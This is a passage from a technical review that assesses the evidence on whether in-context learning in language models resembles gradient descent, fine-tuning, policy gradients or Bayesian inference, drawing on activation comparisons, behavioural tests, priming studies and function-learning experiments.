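Their first measure is the percentage of queries that the model gets right with in-context examples, among those that the zero-shot model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

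| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | In-context accuracy | Fine-tuning's corrections also made in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

The scores in the last column average 85.6% for the smaller model, and the larger model's scores average 89.4%. Accuracy alone would account for much of this. If in-context learning were no more likely to succeed on the queries that fine-tuning corrects than on any others, its score would equal its accuracy, which averages 75.5% for the smaller model and 76.5% for the larger one. The informative part is therefore the margin of about 10 percentage points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger. On SST2 and Subj, the smaller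 model's score is slightly below its accuracy. Some of the margin may also arise because fine-tuning corrects the easier queries.

The measure also ignores the queries that the model gets right only in context. On SST2, accuracy was 92.7% in context and 73.9% after fine-tuning, so the two procedures gave different answers to at least 18.8% of the queries. On CB, the score depends on at most 31 queries, because the fine-tuned model answered only 31 of the 56 correctly.

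Dai and colleagues also compared activations. At each layer, they scaled the attention output for the query's last token to unit length and subtracted the zero-shot output, scaled in the same way. They did this with demonstrations in the prompt and again after fine-tuning, then computed the cosine similarity between the two changes. It averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. At a cosine of 0.2, the two changes are about 78 degrees apart, and the direction of one accounts for only about 4% of the squared length of the other.

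The attention comparison used the pre-softmax weights that the last token gives to the query's own tokens. In the smaller model, the in-context weights had a cosine similarity of 0.338 with the zero-shot weights and 0.442 with the fine-tuned weights. In the larger model, the similarities were 0.355 and 0.434. Much of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned similarities comes from the AGNews dataset. Without it, the gap falls from 0.104 to about 0.056 in the smaller model and from 0.079 to about 0.032 in the larger.

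The last measure compares attention to the demonstrations. A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt, so Dai and colleagues used a substitute, the dot product between the attention query vectors of the training tokens and that of the last token. Its rank correlations with the in-context attention weights were 0.193 and 0.214, so the two rankings ordered about 60% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Tokens that resemble the query's last token might rank high in both lists for that reason alone.

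Random changes are a weak baseline for all these comparisons. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* suggests that any two changes that improve a model's answers may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever mechanism produces them. The post also argues that two linear models running the same algorithm should have a cosine of 1. That standard is fair for a claim of exact equivalence but strict for the looser claim that in-context learning and fine-tuning behave similarly.

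Dai and colleagues also tried to use the duality to improve attention. They added a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to the attention output, by analogy with gradient descent with momentum. They trained two language models of 350 million parameters, one with this addition. With it, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 15.14 to 15.02 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and average in-context accuracy on six datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as further support for their account. However, the added term gives more weight to recent tokens, and they note that this was already known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't require the values to be gradients. The term also leaves out the keys, whereas momentum applied to the supposed weight update would average the products $v_i k_i^\top$.

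### Random updates and untrained networks

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that scaling the attention outputs to unit length inflates the similarity. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and suppose that in-context learning and fine-tuning each add a random vector to it, $r$ and $r'$. In a space with many dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are nearly perpendicular. If $r$ and $r'$ each have three times the squared length of $z$, both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. Scaling all outputs to unit length and subtracting then gives changes proportional to $r - z$ and $r' - z$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine is

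$$\frac{(r - z)^\top (r' - z)}{\|r - z\|\,\|r' - z\|} = \frac{\|z\|^2}{(2\|z\|)^2} = \frac14 ,$$

although the two updates have nothing in common. This is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. The same calculation for random vectors that are $c$ times as long as $z$ gives $\tfrac12\big(1 - 1/\sqrt{1 + c^2}\big)$, which is 0.15 for $c = 1$ and approaches 0.5 for very large updates.

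Because real updates are not random, the size of the distortion has to be measured. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102. They also changed the attention-weight measure to compare changes from the zero-shot weights instead of the weights themselves. Otherwise, the zero-shot part shared by both sets of weights can dominate the cosine, and the size of the fine-tuning step affects the result.

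They then applied the corrected measures to two networks without pretraining. One had entirely random weights, and the other kept the pretrained embeddings and LayerNorm parameters but had random weights elsewhere. Neither can have learned to learn in context. The table averages their results over five of the six datasets (all but AGNews).

| Network | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
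|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights with pretrained embeddings and LayerNorm | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights only | 0.09 | 0.15 |

A similarity of 0.1 in the attention outputs can therefore arise without a learned optimiser, perhaps from the architecture or from giving both procedures the same examples. The attention-weight results are less damaging to the fine-tuning claim, since the pretrained model scored higher on average. It scored higher than the untrained model on SST2, SST5 and Subj, about the same on CB, and lower on MR. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones thus holds for the outputs but not for the attention weights.

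These results remove most of the support that Dai and colleagues' activation measurements gave the fine-tuning claim, but they don't refute the claim. Both studies assume the correspondence holds separately in every layer, and Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that a looser one might exist. Shen and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing only the models' outputs.

### Gradients that come from later layers

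Deutch and colleagues' second objection concerns the order of computation. Demonstrations in the prompt can affect the attention output of layer 5 only through the first five layers. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 is computed from the error at the model's output and propagated back through every later layer. A forward pass reaches layer 5 before those later layers have run, so it cannot directly obtain that gradient. The problem rarely arises in the regression constructions, where the implicit linear model has only one layer and its error is available immediately.

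A forward pass could get around this by simulating a complete smaller model, including its backward pass. Deutch and colleagues cite a 2023 construction by Panigrahi and colleagues that does so, but know of no evidence that real language models work this way.

They propose a variant called layer-causal gradient descent. It treats the output of each attention layer as if it were the model's final output, passing it through the final LayerNorm and the output embeddings to predict the next token. The cross-entropy loss of that prediction updates only that layer's weights, one token at a time, and no gradient flows to other layers. The table compares how similar this variant and ordinary fine-tuning are to in-context learning, averaged over all six datasets.

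| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-causal variant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output, scaled as by Dai and colleagues | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Change in attention output, unscaled | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Change in attention weights | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The variant resembles in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning does on three of the four measures. It may do worse on the fourth because it has larger gradients and moves the attention weights further from their zero-shot values, which lowers the cosine of the raw weights. Larger updates could also explain part of the improvement on the other measures, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule this out. On AGNews, however, the variant did worse on both unscaled changes. Its advantage in attention weights came mainly from the first half of the network, and ordinary fine-tuning was clearly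 closer to in-context learning in layers 12 to 17.

Layer-causal descent is also hard to carry out in a forward pass. It differentiates each layer, including its softmax, and Deutch and colleagues concede that a single attention layer could not plausibly compute this derivative. It does not approximate ordinary fine-tuning either, since the cosine similarity between the two kinds of update was only about 0.1 to 0.2 for most datasets. If it does describe in-context learning better, it does so as a learning procedure different from fine-tuning.

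Some researchers now start from the differences between in-context learning and fine-tuning. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* treats the two as distinct learning algorithms and tracks how their biases and internal representations develop in medium-sized models. According to its abstract, in-context learning preserves rich representations of the input, and earlier work had found that the two generalise differently.

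### Context as a change to the MLP

Dherin and colleagues instead derive an exact identity that places the implicit update in the MLP. The update replaces the MLP's first matrix $W$ with $W' = W + W(a' - a)a^\top / \|a\|^2$, where $a$ and $a'$ are a token's attention outputs without and with the demonstrations. The identity holds without linear attention and for any form of prompt, provided $a$ is not zero.

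A June 2026 revision describes this update more fully. Many other matrices would also work, since any matrix that sends $a$ to zero can be added to $W'$, but $W'$ makes the smallest change to $W$, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Real transformer blocks also have skip connections, which carry the attention output past the MLP, so the exact version also adds the vector $a' - a$ to the MLP's output bias. Applying both changes block by block extends the identity to a whole transformer. In a trained ten-layer network, the outputs with the real context and with the altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. This confirms the algebra, but the identity would also hold in an untrained network.

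The smallest change is also a very local one. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix and that the demonstrations move the attention output of one token from $a = (1, 0)$ to $a' = (1, 1)$. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), as required. Another token whose attention output without the demonstrations is (0, 1) gets (0, 1) from both $W$ and $W'$, so for that token the new matrix carries no information from the demonstrations at all. This happens in every direction perpendicular to $a$. People normally fine-tune a model so that training on some examples will improve its answers to others, and the exact update has no such effect by design.

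The gradient-descent form of this result uses the loss $\mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$ for each new token in the prompt. Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that the token causes in the MLP's input, mapped through the original $W$, multiplied by $a^\top$, and negated. Like the loss for Dai and colleagues' sum, this loss is linear in $W$ and has no minimum. It also depends on the attention output with the new token, so one can write it down only after the model has processed that token.

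The identity also holds when a recurrent neural network (RNN) replaces the attention layer. Dherin and colleagues tried this and found that with attention the implicit updates stabilized as the context grew, but with the RNN they stayed unstable. They suggest this is why RNNs are worse at in-context learning. The identity alone therefore cannot explain in-context learning, because it holds both for networks that do it well and for networks that do it badly. The difference lies in how the context changes the attention output, which the identity takes as given.

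Dherin and colleagues also look for a single update that serves many queries, which would be much closer to fine-tuning. For a fixed context, they take $K$ calibration queries and find the matrix $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \|\Delta a_k - W(a'_k - a_k)\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary least squares, which can be exact only if the context's effect on the MLP's input is a linear function of the attention output without the context. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the approximation improved as $K$ grew from 1 to 100, and on 100 new queries it approached the accuracy of the model with the full context. Linear regression is a favourable case, since the correct answer is linear in the query. Computing $\Delta$ also requires running the model with the context on the calibration queries, so the method compresses what the model has learned in context but doesn't explain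 how the model learned it.

Their remaining experiment compares the implicit updates with those from actual fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the MLP weights of a regression-trained transformer on the demonstrations by stochastic gradient descent, and calculated the implicit updates for the same demonstrations. Both reduced the test loss in similar ways, and their weight changes stayed closely aligned. Unlike the identity, this agreement could have failed, so it is evidence of similarity. But it comes from a small network on a task where earlier work had already found behaviour close to gradient methods. Running the same comparison on an untrained network, as Deutch and colleagues did for GPT, would show how much of the alignment depends on training.

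### Scored outputs and policy gradients

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the comparison to a different kind of prompt. The prompt contains several earlier outputs for one fixed input, each with a numerical score, and asks for an output with a higher score. There are no correct labels to fit. Their comparison is therefore with policy gradient methods, which reinforcement learning uses to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples outputs $y_i$ with scores $r_i$ and moves the model's parameters by

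$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log P(y_i) ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score.

Their construction uses one linear attention layer. Each token holds an output's score $r_i$ and its embedding, also written $y_i$. The key and query matrices keep only the score, so an output's attention weight equals its score. The value matrix keeps only the embedding. The layer therefore adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i y_i$ to the hidden state $h$ from which the model makes its prediction.

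To compare this with REINFORCE, suppose that the probability of an output is proportional to $\exp(h^\top W_{\text{out}}\, y)$. The gradient of $\log P(y_i)$ with respect to $h$ is then $W_{\text{out}}(y_i - \bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the average embedding under the current distribution. The centred scores $r_i - \bar r$ add up to zero, so the terms with $\bar y$ cancel. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is the identity matrix, the REINFORCE update to $h$ is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, y_i$. This equals the output of the attention layer if its tokens contain centred scores. The match is exact only for linear attention, centred scores and an identity output map, and the update changes the hidden state, not the weights. Kaneko and Baldwin call the general relation a structural analogy and do not claim that pretrained models use these matrices.

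Centring the scores affects the direction of the update. If the prompt contains two outputs with scores of 61 and 78, the centred scores are −8.5 and 8.5, so REINFORCE moves the hidden state towards the better output and away from the worse one. With raw scores, the layer moves it towards both, with weights of 61 and 78. A softmax head has the same limitation, because its weights are always positive. Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts contained raw scores, so a language model would need another mechanism to subtract the average.

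They tested five open-weight models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with eight scored outputs per prompt. On a reading-comprehension benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. It fell to about zero when they shuffled the scores among the outputs. They conclude that the models respond to the scores and not to the quality of the outputs. That follows if they correlated the changes with the original scores. If they used the shuffled scores that the models saw, a model that followed the scores should have kept a positive correlation, and the result would count against their conclusion.

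Attention weights also correlated with scores, at 0.29 to 0.43 on average and up to 0.71 in single layers. But the prompts listed the outputs in ascending order of score, so a head that favoured recent text and ignored the scores would also produce a positive correlation. Kaneko and Baldwin got better evidence by setting the activations at the score tokens to zero. This weakened the link between scores and probabilities, most sharply in the later layers, which shows that the models use the scores but not that they compute a policy gradient.

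The most direct test compared the changes in log-probability caused by the prompt with those caused by one actual REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. The cosine between the two sets of changes was above 0.45 for every model and task. As with Dai and colleagues' attention outputs, a shared component could account for some of this similarity. If both the prompt and the REINFORCE step make all eight outputs more probable, the cosine can be high even if they disagree about which outputs to favour. For example, the changes (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, although they rank the two outputs in opposite orders. Subtracting the average change from each set before comparing them would separate this shared increase from agreement about which outputs to favour.

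## Behavioural tests on pretrained language models

Behavioural tests use only a model's predictions, so they need no assumption about which layer would hold an update. If in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent, any change in the demonstrations must affect both in the same way. Researchers have therefore varied the order, number and labels of the demonstrations, and how surprising each one is. They have also asked language models to fit numerical functions.

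### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues define equivalence to mean that a model with demonstrations in its prompt gives the same output as an updated model without them. Reordering the demonstrations must then change both outputs by the same amount. Order doesn't affect batch gradient descent, because it averages the gradient over all the demonstrations. It does affect in-context learning, as Lu and colleagues showed in 2022, so the two cannot be equivalent. The same reasoning applies if batch gradient descent changes only the weights of an implicit linear model.

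Shen and colleagues measured the difference in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. They put the same eight AGNews demonstrations into ten random orders and recorded how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than after fine-tuning, even with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, whose small batches can make fine-tuning depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

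The argument is valid, but it refutes only exact equality with batch gradient descent. Gradient descent on one demonstration at a time, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, depends on order. In the worked example, the predictions for the two orders differ by 1.08 after one pass. The gap shrinks to about 0.19 after five passes and 0.03 after ten, because both orders approach the weights that fit the data exactly. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes and found that order sensitivity fell as training went on. A transformer processes its prompt once, so a single pass with a large learning rate would have been a fairer comparison.

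A causal mask also makes a transformer sensitive to order when it approximates batch gradient descent. With the mask, the two-layer version of von Oswald and colleagues' construction predicts 0.51 for the worked example in its original order. If the demonstrations are swapped, it predicts 0.24, the same as two exact gradient steps. The order sensitivity of LLaMA-7B could therefore come from an imperfect implementation of batch gradient descent. But defending the implicit-model claim this way would require calculating how much order sensitivity the mask should cause and comparing that with measurements.

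### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Shen and colleagues then compared the two procedures on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned for 200 passes at four learning rates and computed the loss only on the label tokens. In one version they updated the whole model, and in another they updated only the value matrix $W_V$ of a single layer, as a stand-in for the implicit linear model. They chose that layer at random from the last four layers or from the middle of the network.

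They used three measures. Accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two output distributions have in common. The third is the cosine similarity between the two distributions' probabilities for the shared tokens. If the top tens differ, this is divided by the square root of the number of tokens in each that are not shared.

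In-context learning differed clearly from every version of fine-tuning on all three measures. As a baseline for the two measures of overlap, Shen and colleagues compared in-context predictions for two orders of the same demonstrations. These predictions resembled each other more than either set resembled the fine-tuned model's. On AGNews, the gap in results between in-context learning and fine-tuning was about as large for GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo and GPT-J (1.5 to 6 billion parameters) as for LLaMA-7B.

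The overlap measures are a weak basis for concluding that the two procedures differ in kind. Suppose two models both give the correct label a probability of 0.99 but share only five of their top ten tokens. Their predictions are nearly identical, yet their token overlap is 0.5 and the third measure is about 0.45. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs had little overlap, so low overlap does not by itself show that two models were produced by different kinds of procedure.

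The accuracy results are more informative. Fine-tuning did badly with eight examples and needed 512 to reach an accuracy comparable to that of in-context learning with a few.

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 512 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| RTE | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| AGNews | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

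On SST-2 and RTE, which have two labels each, the model fine-tuned on eight examples did no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues suggest that in context the model recognises a familiar task from the demonstrations and relies on what it learned about that task in pretraining. With a single demonstration, one of the fine-tuning versions had almost the same accuracy as in-context learning on each dataset, but the closest version varied by dataset, and its output distributions still differed from the in-context ones.

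These results are strong evidence against the fine-tuning claim, at least for this model and ordinary fine-tuning, but they are much less relevant to the implicit-model claim. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the forward pass changes the tokens' label entries and leaves the value matrix unchanged. Fine-tuning $W_V$ on the model's final loss also backpropagates the gradient through all the later layers, which the construction does not do. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights for an implicit model. Since the implicit model is supposed to be in the activations, it might not correspond to any such subset.

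The closest newer counterpart is *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models*, a 2026 conference paper that uses Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20B. Each input is a pair of whole numbers below 100, and a straight line divides the pairs into two classes labelled "Baz" and "Rud". The model sees up to 200 examples of each class, either in context or through fine-tuning, in the same order. In Llama 3 8B, the main model, both methods learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy, unlike in the experiments on LLaMA-7B. One possible reason is that prior knowledge gives in-context learning less of an advantage when the labels are meaningless.

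In-context learning and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but made different errors. With few examples, in-context learning tended to give the same prediction for inputs that shared a number with a demonstration. It also favoured a boundary near the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Fine-tuning favoured the diagonal less and gave more confident predictions. The in-context biases appeared in the other model families too. Inside Llama 3 and Qwen 3, fine-tuning made the activations cluster by label from the middle layers on, while in-context learning kept them distinct for different inputs.

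One test in that paper is hard to reconcile with any form of gradient descent on the demonstrations. When the prompt strictly alternated between the two classes, starting with class 1, the model assigned class 1 to every query, even inputs that the prompt had labelled as class 2. It continued the pattern of labels regardless of the inputs. Training on one demonstration at a time would, if anything, favour the class seen last, which was class 2. Alternation with a longer period had little or no effect, so this failure is specific to strict alternation.

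### Do the weights have to be sparse?

Shen and colleagues also argue that the weights of real language models differ greatly from those in the constructions. In Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ have ones on part of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the input and the label each have 4,096 entries, the width of LLaMA-7B's token vectors, each of these matrices has 4,096 ones among about 67 million entries, so more than 99.99% of its entries are zero. About 75% of the entries in $W_V$ would also be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the entries below a small threshold in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J and found much lower proportions.

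This shows that language models do not contain those exact matrices, but the procedure does not require them. Suppose that a token has two entries, an input and a label, and that the layer compares only inputs. Rotating the token space by 45 degrees changes the comparison matrix as follows:

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

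If the other matrices rotate in the same way, the network computes the same predictions even when this matrix has no zeros, so the sparse version has no advantage in training. The rank of the matrix stays at 1 under any rotation, so rank would be a fairer measure than sparsity.

Between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, GPT-J's weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy on AGNews barely moved. Shen and colleagues conclude that a proof for one choice of weights cannot establish that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in real models. That is correct, but the observation does not count against the gradient descent hypothesis, since many different sets of weights can carry out the same procedure.

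### Surprising examples and larger updates

A gradient step is larger when the current prediction is worse. Psycholinguists have looked for the same property in people. English speakers can say "the nurse sent the patient a letter" (the double-object form) or "the nurse sent a letter to the patient" (the prepositional form), and each verb has its own bias towards one form. People are more likely to use a form they have just heard or read, an effect called structural priming. The effect is stronger when the form is unusual for its verb. This inverse frequency effect suggests that people learn from prediction errors, because a lingering memory of the form would not depend on how surprising the form was.

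Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested for the effect in language models. They put a prime sentence before a target sentence that used a different verb and shared no content words with it. They then calculated the preference for the prepositional form,

$$\frac{P(\text{prepositional target})}{P(\text{prepositional target}) + P(\text{double-object target})} ,$$

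for each of 22 prime verbs and plotted it against the verb's bias towards that form. Error-driven learning predicts a downward slope whichever form the prime takes. After a double-object prime, a verb that usually takes the prepositional form is surprising and shifts the preference further towards the double object. After a prepositional prime, such a verb is unsurprising and shifts the preference less towards the prepositional form.

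As a check, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on single prime sentences, and both slopes were negative. They then measured in-context priming in seven models without changing any weights. The table gives most of the slopes for sentences with a pronoun as the recipient.

| Model | Slope after a prepositional prime | Slope after a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 |
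| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 | −0.099 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 | −0.078 |

The 95% confidence intervals for all the GPT-2 slopes included zero. After a double-object prime, the intervals for Llama 2 and GPT-3 lay entirely below zero. After a prepositional prime, only those for Llama 2 13B and GPT-3 did. The effect is modest. In GPT-3, moving from a verb that never takes the prepositional form to one that always does lowers the preference by about 0.08, compared with a difference of 0.18 between the two kinds of prime. For sentences without pronouns, every interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the rarity of such sentences in training data.

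This evidence suggests that the update depends on the current error, which Dai and colleagues' algebra could not guarantee. Least squares and Newton iteration also depend on how far the labels are from expectations, so the evidence does not single out gradient descent. Bayesian inference can produce the effect too. Suppose that a text is equally likely to favour the prepositional or the double-object form, and that this preference shifts a verb's log-odds of taking the prepositional form by +1 or −1. If a verb with log-odds of −2 then appears in the prepositional form, the probability that the text favours this form rises from 0.5 to 0.85. For a verb with log-odds of +2, it rises only to 0.57.

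Zhou and colleagues follow the psycholinguistic literature in assuming that only an error-driven mechanism can produce the effect. That holds only if "error-driven" is broad enough to include this kind of Bayesian updating. Their wording became more cautious after the first version of the paper, which was titled *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Gradient-Based Learning?* (2024). *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) independently reports inverse frequency effects in language models.

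A follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), looked for the error inside Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Zhou and colleagues averaged activations from primed sentences and added the average to the activations for a sentence without a prime. From about layer 15 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, this produced ordinary priming but not the inverse frequency effect; the slopes were positive instead. The averages contained a signal combining the verb's bias with the form that had appeared. Changing this signal shifted the predictions in proportion, but it did not produce error-driven behaviour when left unchanged. The activations were taken only at the verb, so the relevant computation may happen later in the sentence.

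There is less evidence on newer models. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) computes priming scores for 24 models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but it studies garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. Zhou and colleagues predicted in 2025 that larger models would show a stronger inverse frequency effect, but their 2026 experiments tested averaged activations in Llama models instead.

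### Changing the labels

Any method that fits a function to the demonstrations depends on their labels. Swapping the two labels in the worked example changes the least-squares prediction from −1 to 5, and the prediction of one gradient step from 0.3 to 0.9. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in classification prompts with random ones and found that language models did almost as well as with the correct labels. Researchers still use this result to argue against theories built on labelled prompts, for example in *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026).

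If accuracy barely depends on the labels, the model cannot be getting most of its accuracy by fitting them. This result fits the Bayesian account better, because the inputs and format may already identify a familiar task. But it came from tasks that models could largely solve from pretraining. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they flipped the labels, larger models were more likely to follow the flipped labels, while smaller models relied more on the usual meaning of the words.

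Both studies are now dated because they tested models from 2023 or earlier. The task with the labels "Baz" and "Rud" gives newer evidence on the same question. The inputs and label words give no clue to which side of the line is "Baz", so Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 could only have learned it from how the examples were labelled. Current models can therefore learn from labels when pretraining cannot supply the answer, but this does not show how much they use labels on familiar tasks.

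de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, asks whether such behaviour deserves the name. He argues that in-context learning fits a mathematical definition of learning, although the model relies on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt without explicitly encoding what it has observed. His experiments tried to separate learning from memorisation, pretraining and the wording of prompts. They covered four language models and nine families of tasks based on formal languages, with up to 100 examples per prompt. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples, and the differences between models and prompting styles shrank.

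The definition requires only that errors become small with enough examples, so gradient descent, a lookup of stored tasks and pattern copying could all qualify. De Wynter's answer rules out the view that demonstrations only ever trigger a memorised response, but it is not evidence for one learning algorithm over another.

### Regression and function learning

Language models can also fit numerical functions in context, which allows experiments closer to those on regression-trained transformers. In 2024, Vacareanu and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could outperform standard supervised methods on some nonlinear regression tasks. Nafar and colleagues found the same year that performance depended strongly on how they presented the demonstrations. A regression method would make the same predictions from the same numbers however they were presented, so a language model's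 results depend on how it processes the prompt as well as on any fitting procedure.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, used a more controlled test. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and so how smooth the functions are. Given noisy observations $y$, the best prediction in squared error at a new input is

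$$k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y ,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the observed inputs, $k_*$ those between the new input and the observed ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is ridge regression on the features that correspond to the kernel.

The functions had one to four input dimensions, and the prompts contained up to 49 demonstrations. The main models were Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Akata and colleagues ran further comparisons on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral models. Qwen 3's errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of demonstrations grew. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

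They also found that the models had much lower errors than a rule that copies the label of the nearest demonstration, and they infer that the models do more than repeat earlier labels. But their noise level makes this comparison weak. The function values and the noise both have variance 0.001, so always answering zero gives an expected absolute error of about 0.036. Copying a neighbour cannot do better on average, even when the neighbour lies at exactly the same input, because the copy includes the neighbour's noise. Perfect knowledge of the function would still leave an error of 0.025, so methods can differ only within a narrow range.

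For the rougher functions, the models sometimes had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression when given only a few demonstrations. No model can have a lower average error than the best possible predictor, so either the difference was due to chance or Gaussian-process regression was not quite the ideal predictor. As with the regression-trained transformers, a low error does not show which method the models used.

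Akata and colleagues next asked which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. For one-dimensional functions, it was a kernel for very rough functions, even when the true functions were smooth. But rough kernels give broader predictive distributions, and they assigned a higher probability than smooth kernels did even to the predictions of Gaussian-process regression with a smooth kernel. After a correction for this, some of the models' predictions fitted smoother kernels better, although these were still kernels for functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth functions lowered the error and shifted the predictions towards smoother kernels. The models' assumptions about functions thus depend on their training, as the Bayesian account predicts. Under a gradient descent account, the shift would have to come from a change in the features or the starting weights.

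### Predictions that should not drift

Error curves cannot show whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with one another. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test this directly. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian model must satisfy the martingale property

$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

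for every $k$. The model has to give the same forecast for the next observation as for one further ahead, because it has no new data about either.

Suppose that 15 of 50 patients recovered and the model began with all recovery rates equally likely. It predicts that the next patient will recover with probability 16/52, or about 0.31. If it then generates that patient's result and treats it as data, its next prediction is 17/53 after a recovery and 16/53 otherwise. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each result, is exactly 16/52. If a model's average prediction changes as it reads its own generated results, the change reflects apparent knowledge that no real data supports.

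Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models random sequences of binary results or Gaussian numbers, or short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They sampled many continuations from each model and compared them with those of a Bayesian reference model.

On binary sequences with 50 observations, most models stayed within the expected range for 25 further results, though GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more frequent over 100 further results. On Gaussian numbers with a mean of −1, every model shown except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the medical descriptions. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on binary sequences.

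Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results are convincing evidence against the specific hypothesis that the models treat the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant. But a Bayesian model could instead allow that the sequence is a Markov chain, as Park and colleagues' transformers had to, and its forecasts could then legitimately change with $k$. Small failures also accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the correct procedure at each step, it does so at least once in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on short continuations.

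The martingale test does not separate Bayesian inference cleanly from gradient descent. Suppose that a model estimates a recovery rate $p$ by gradient descent on one result at a time, with a fixed step size $a$:

$$p \leftarrow p + a\,(z - p) .$$

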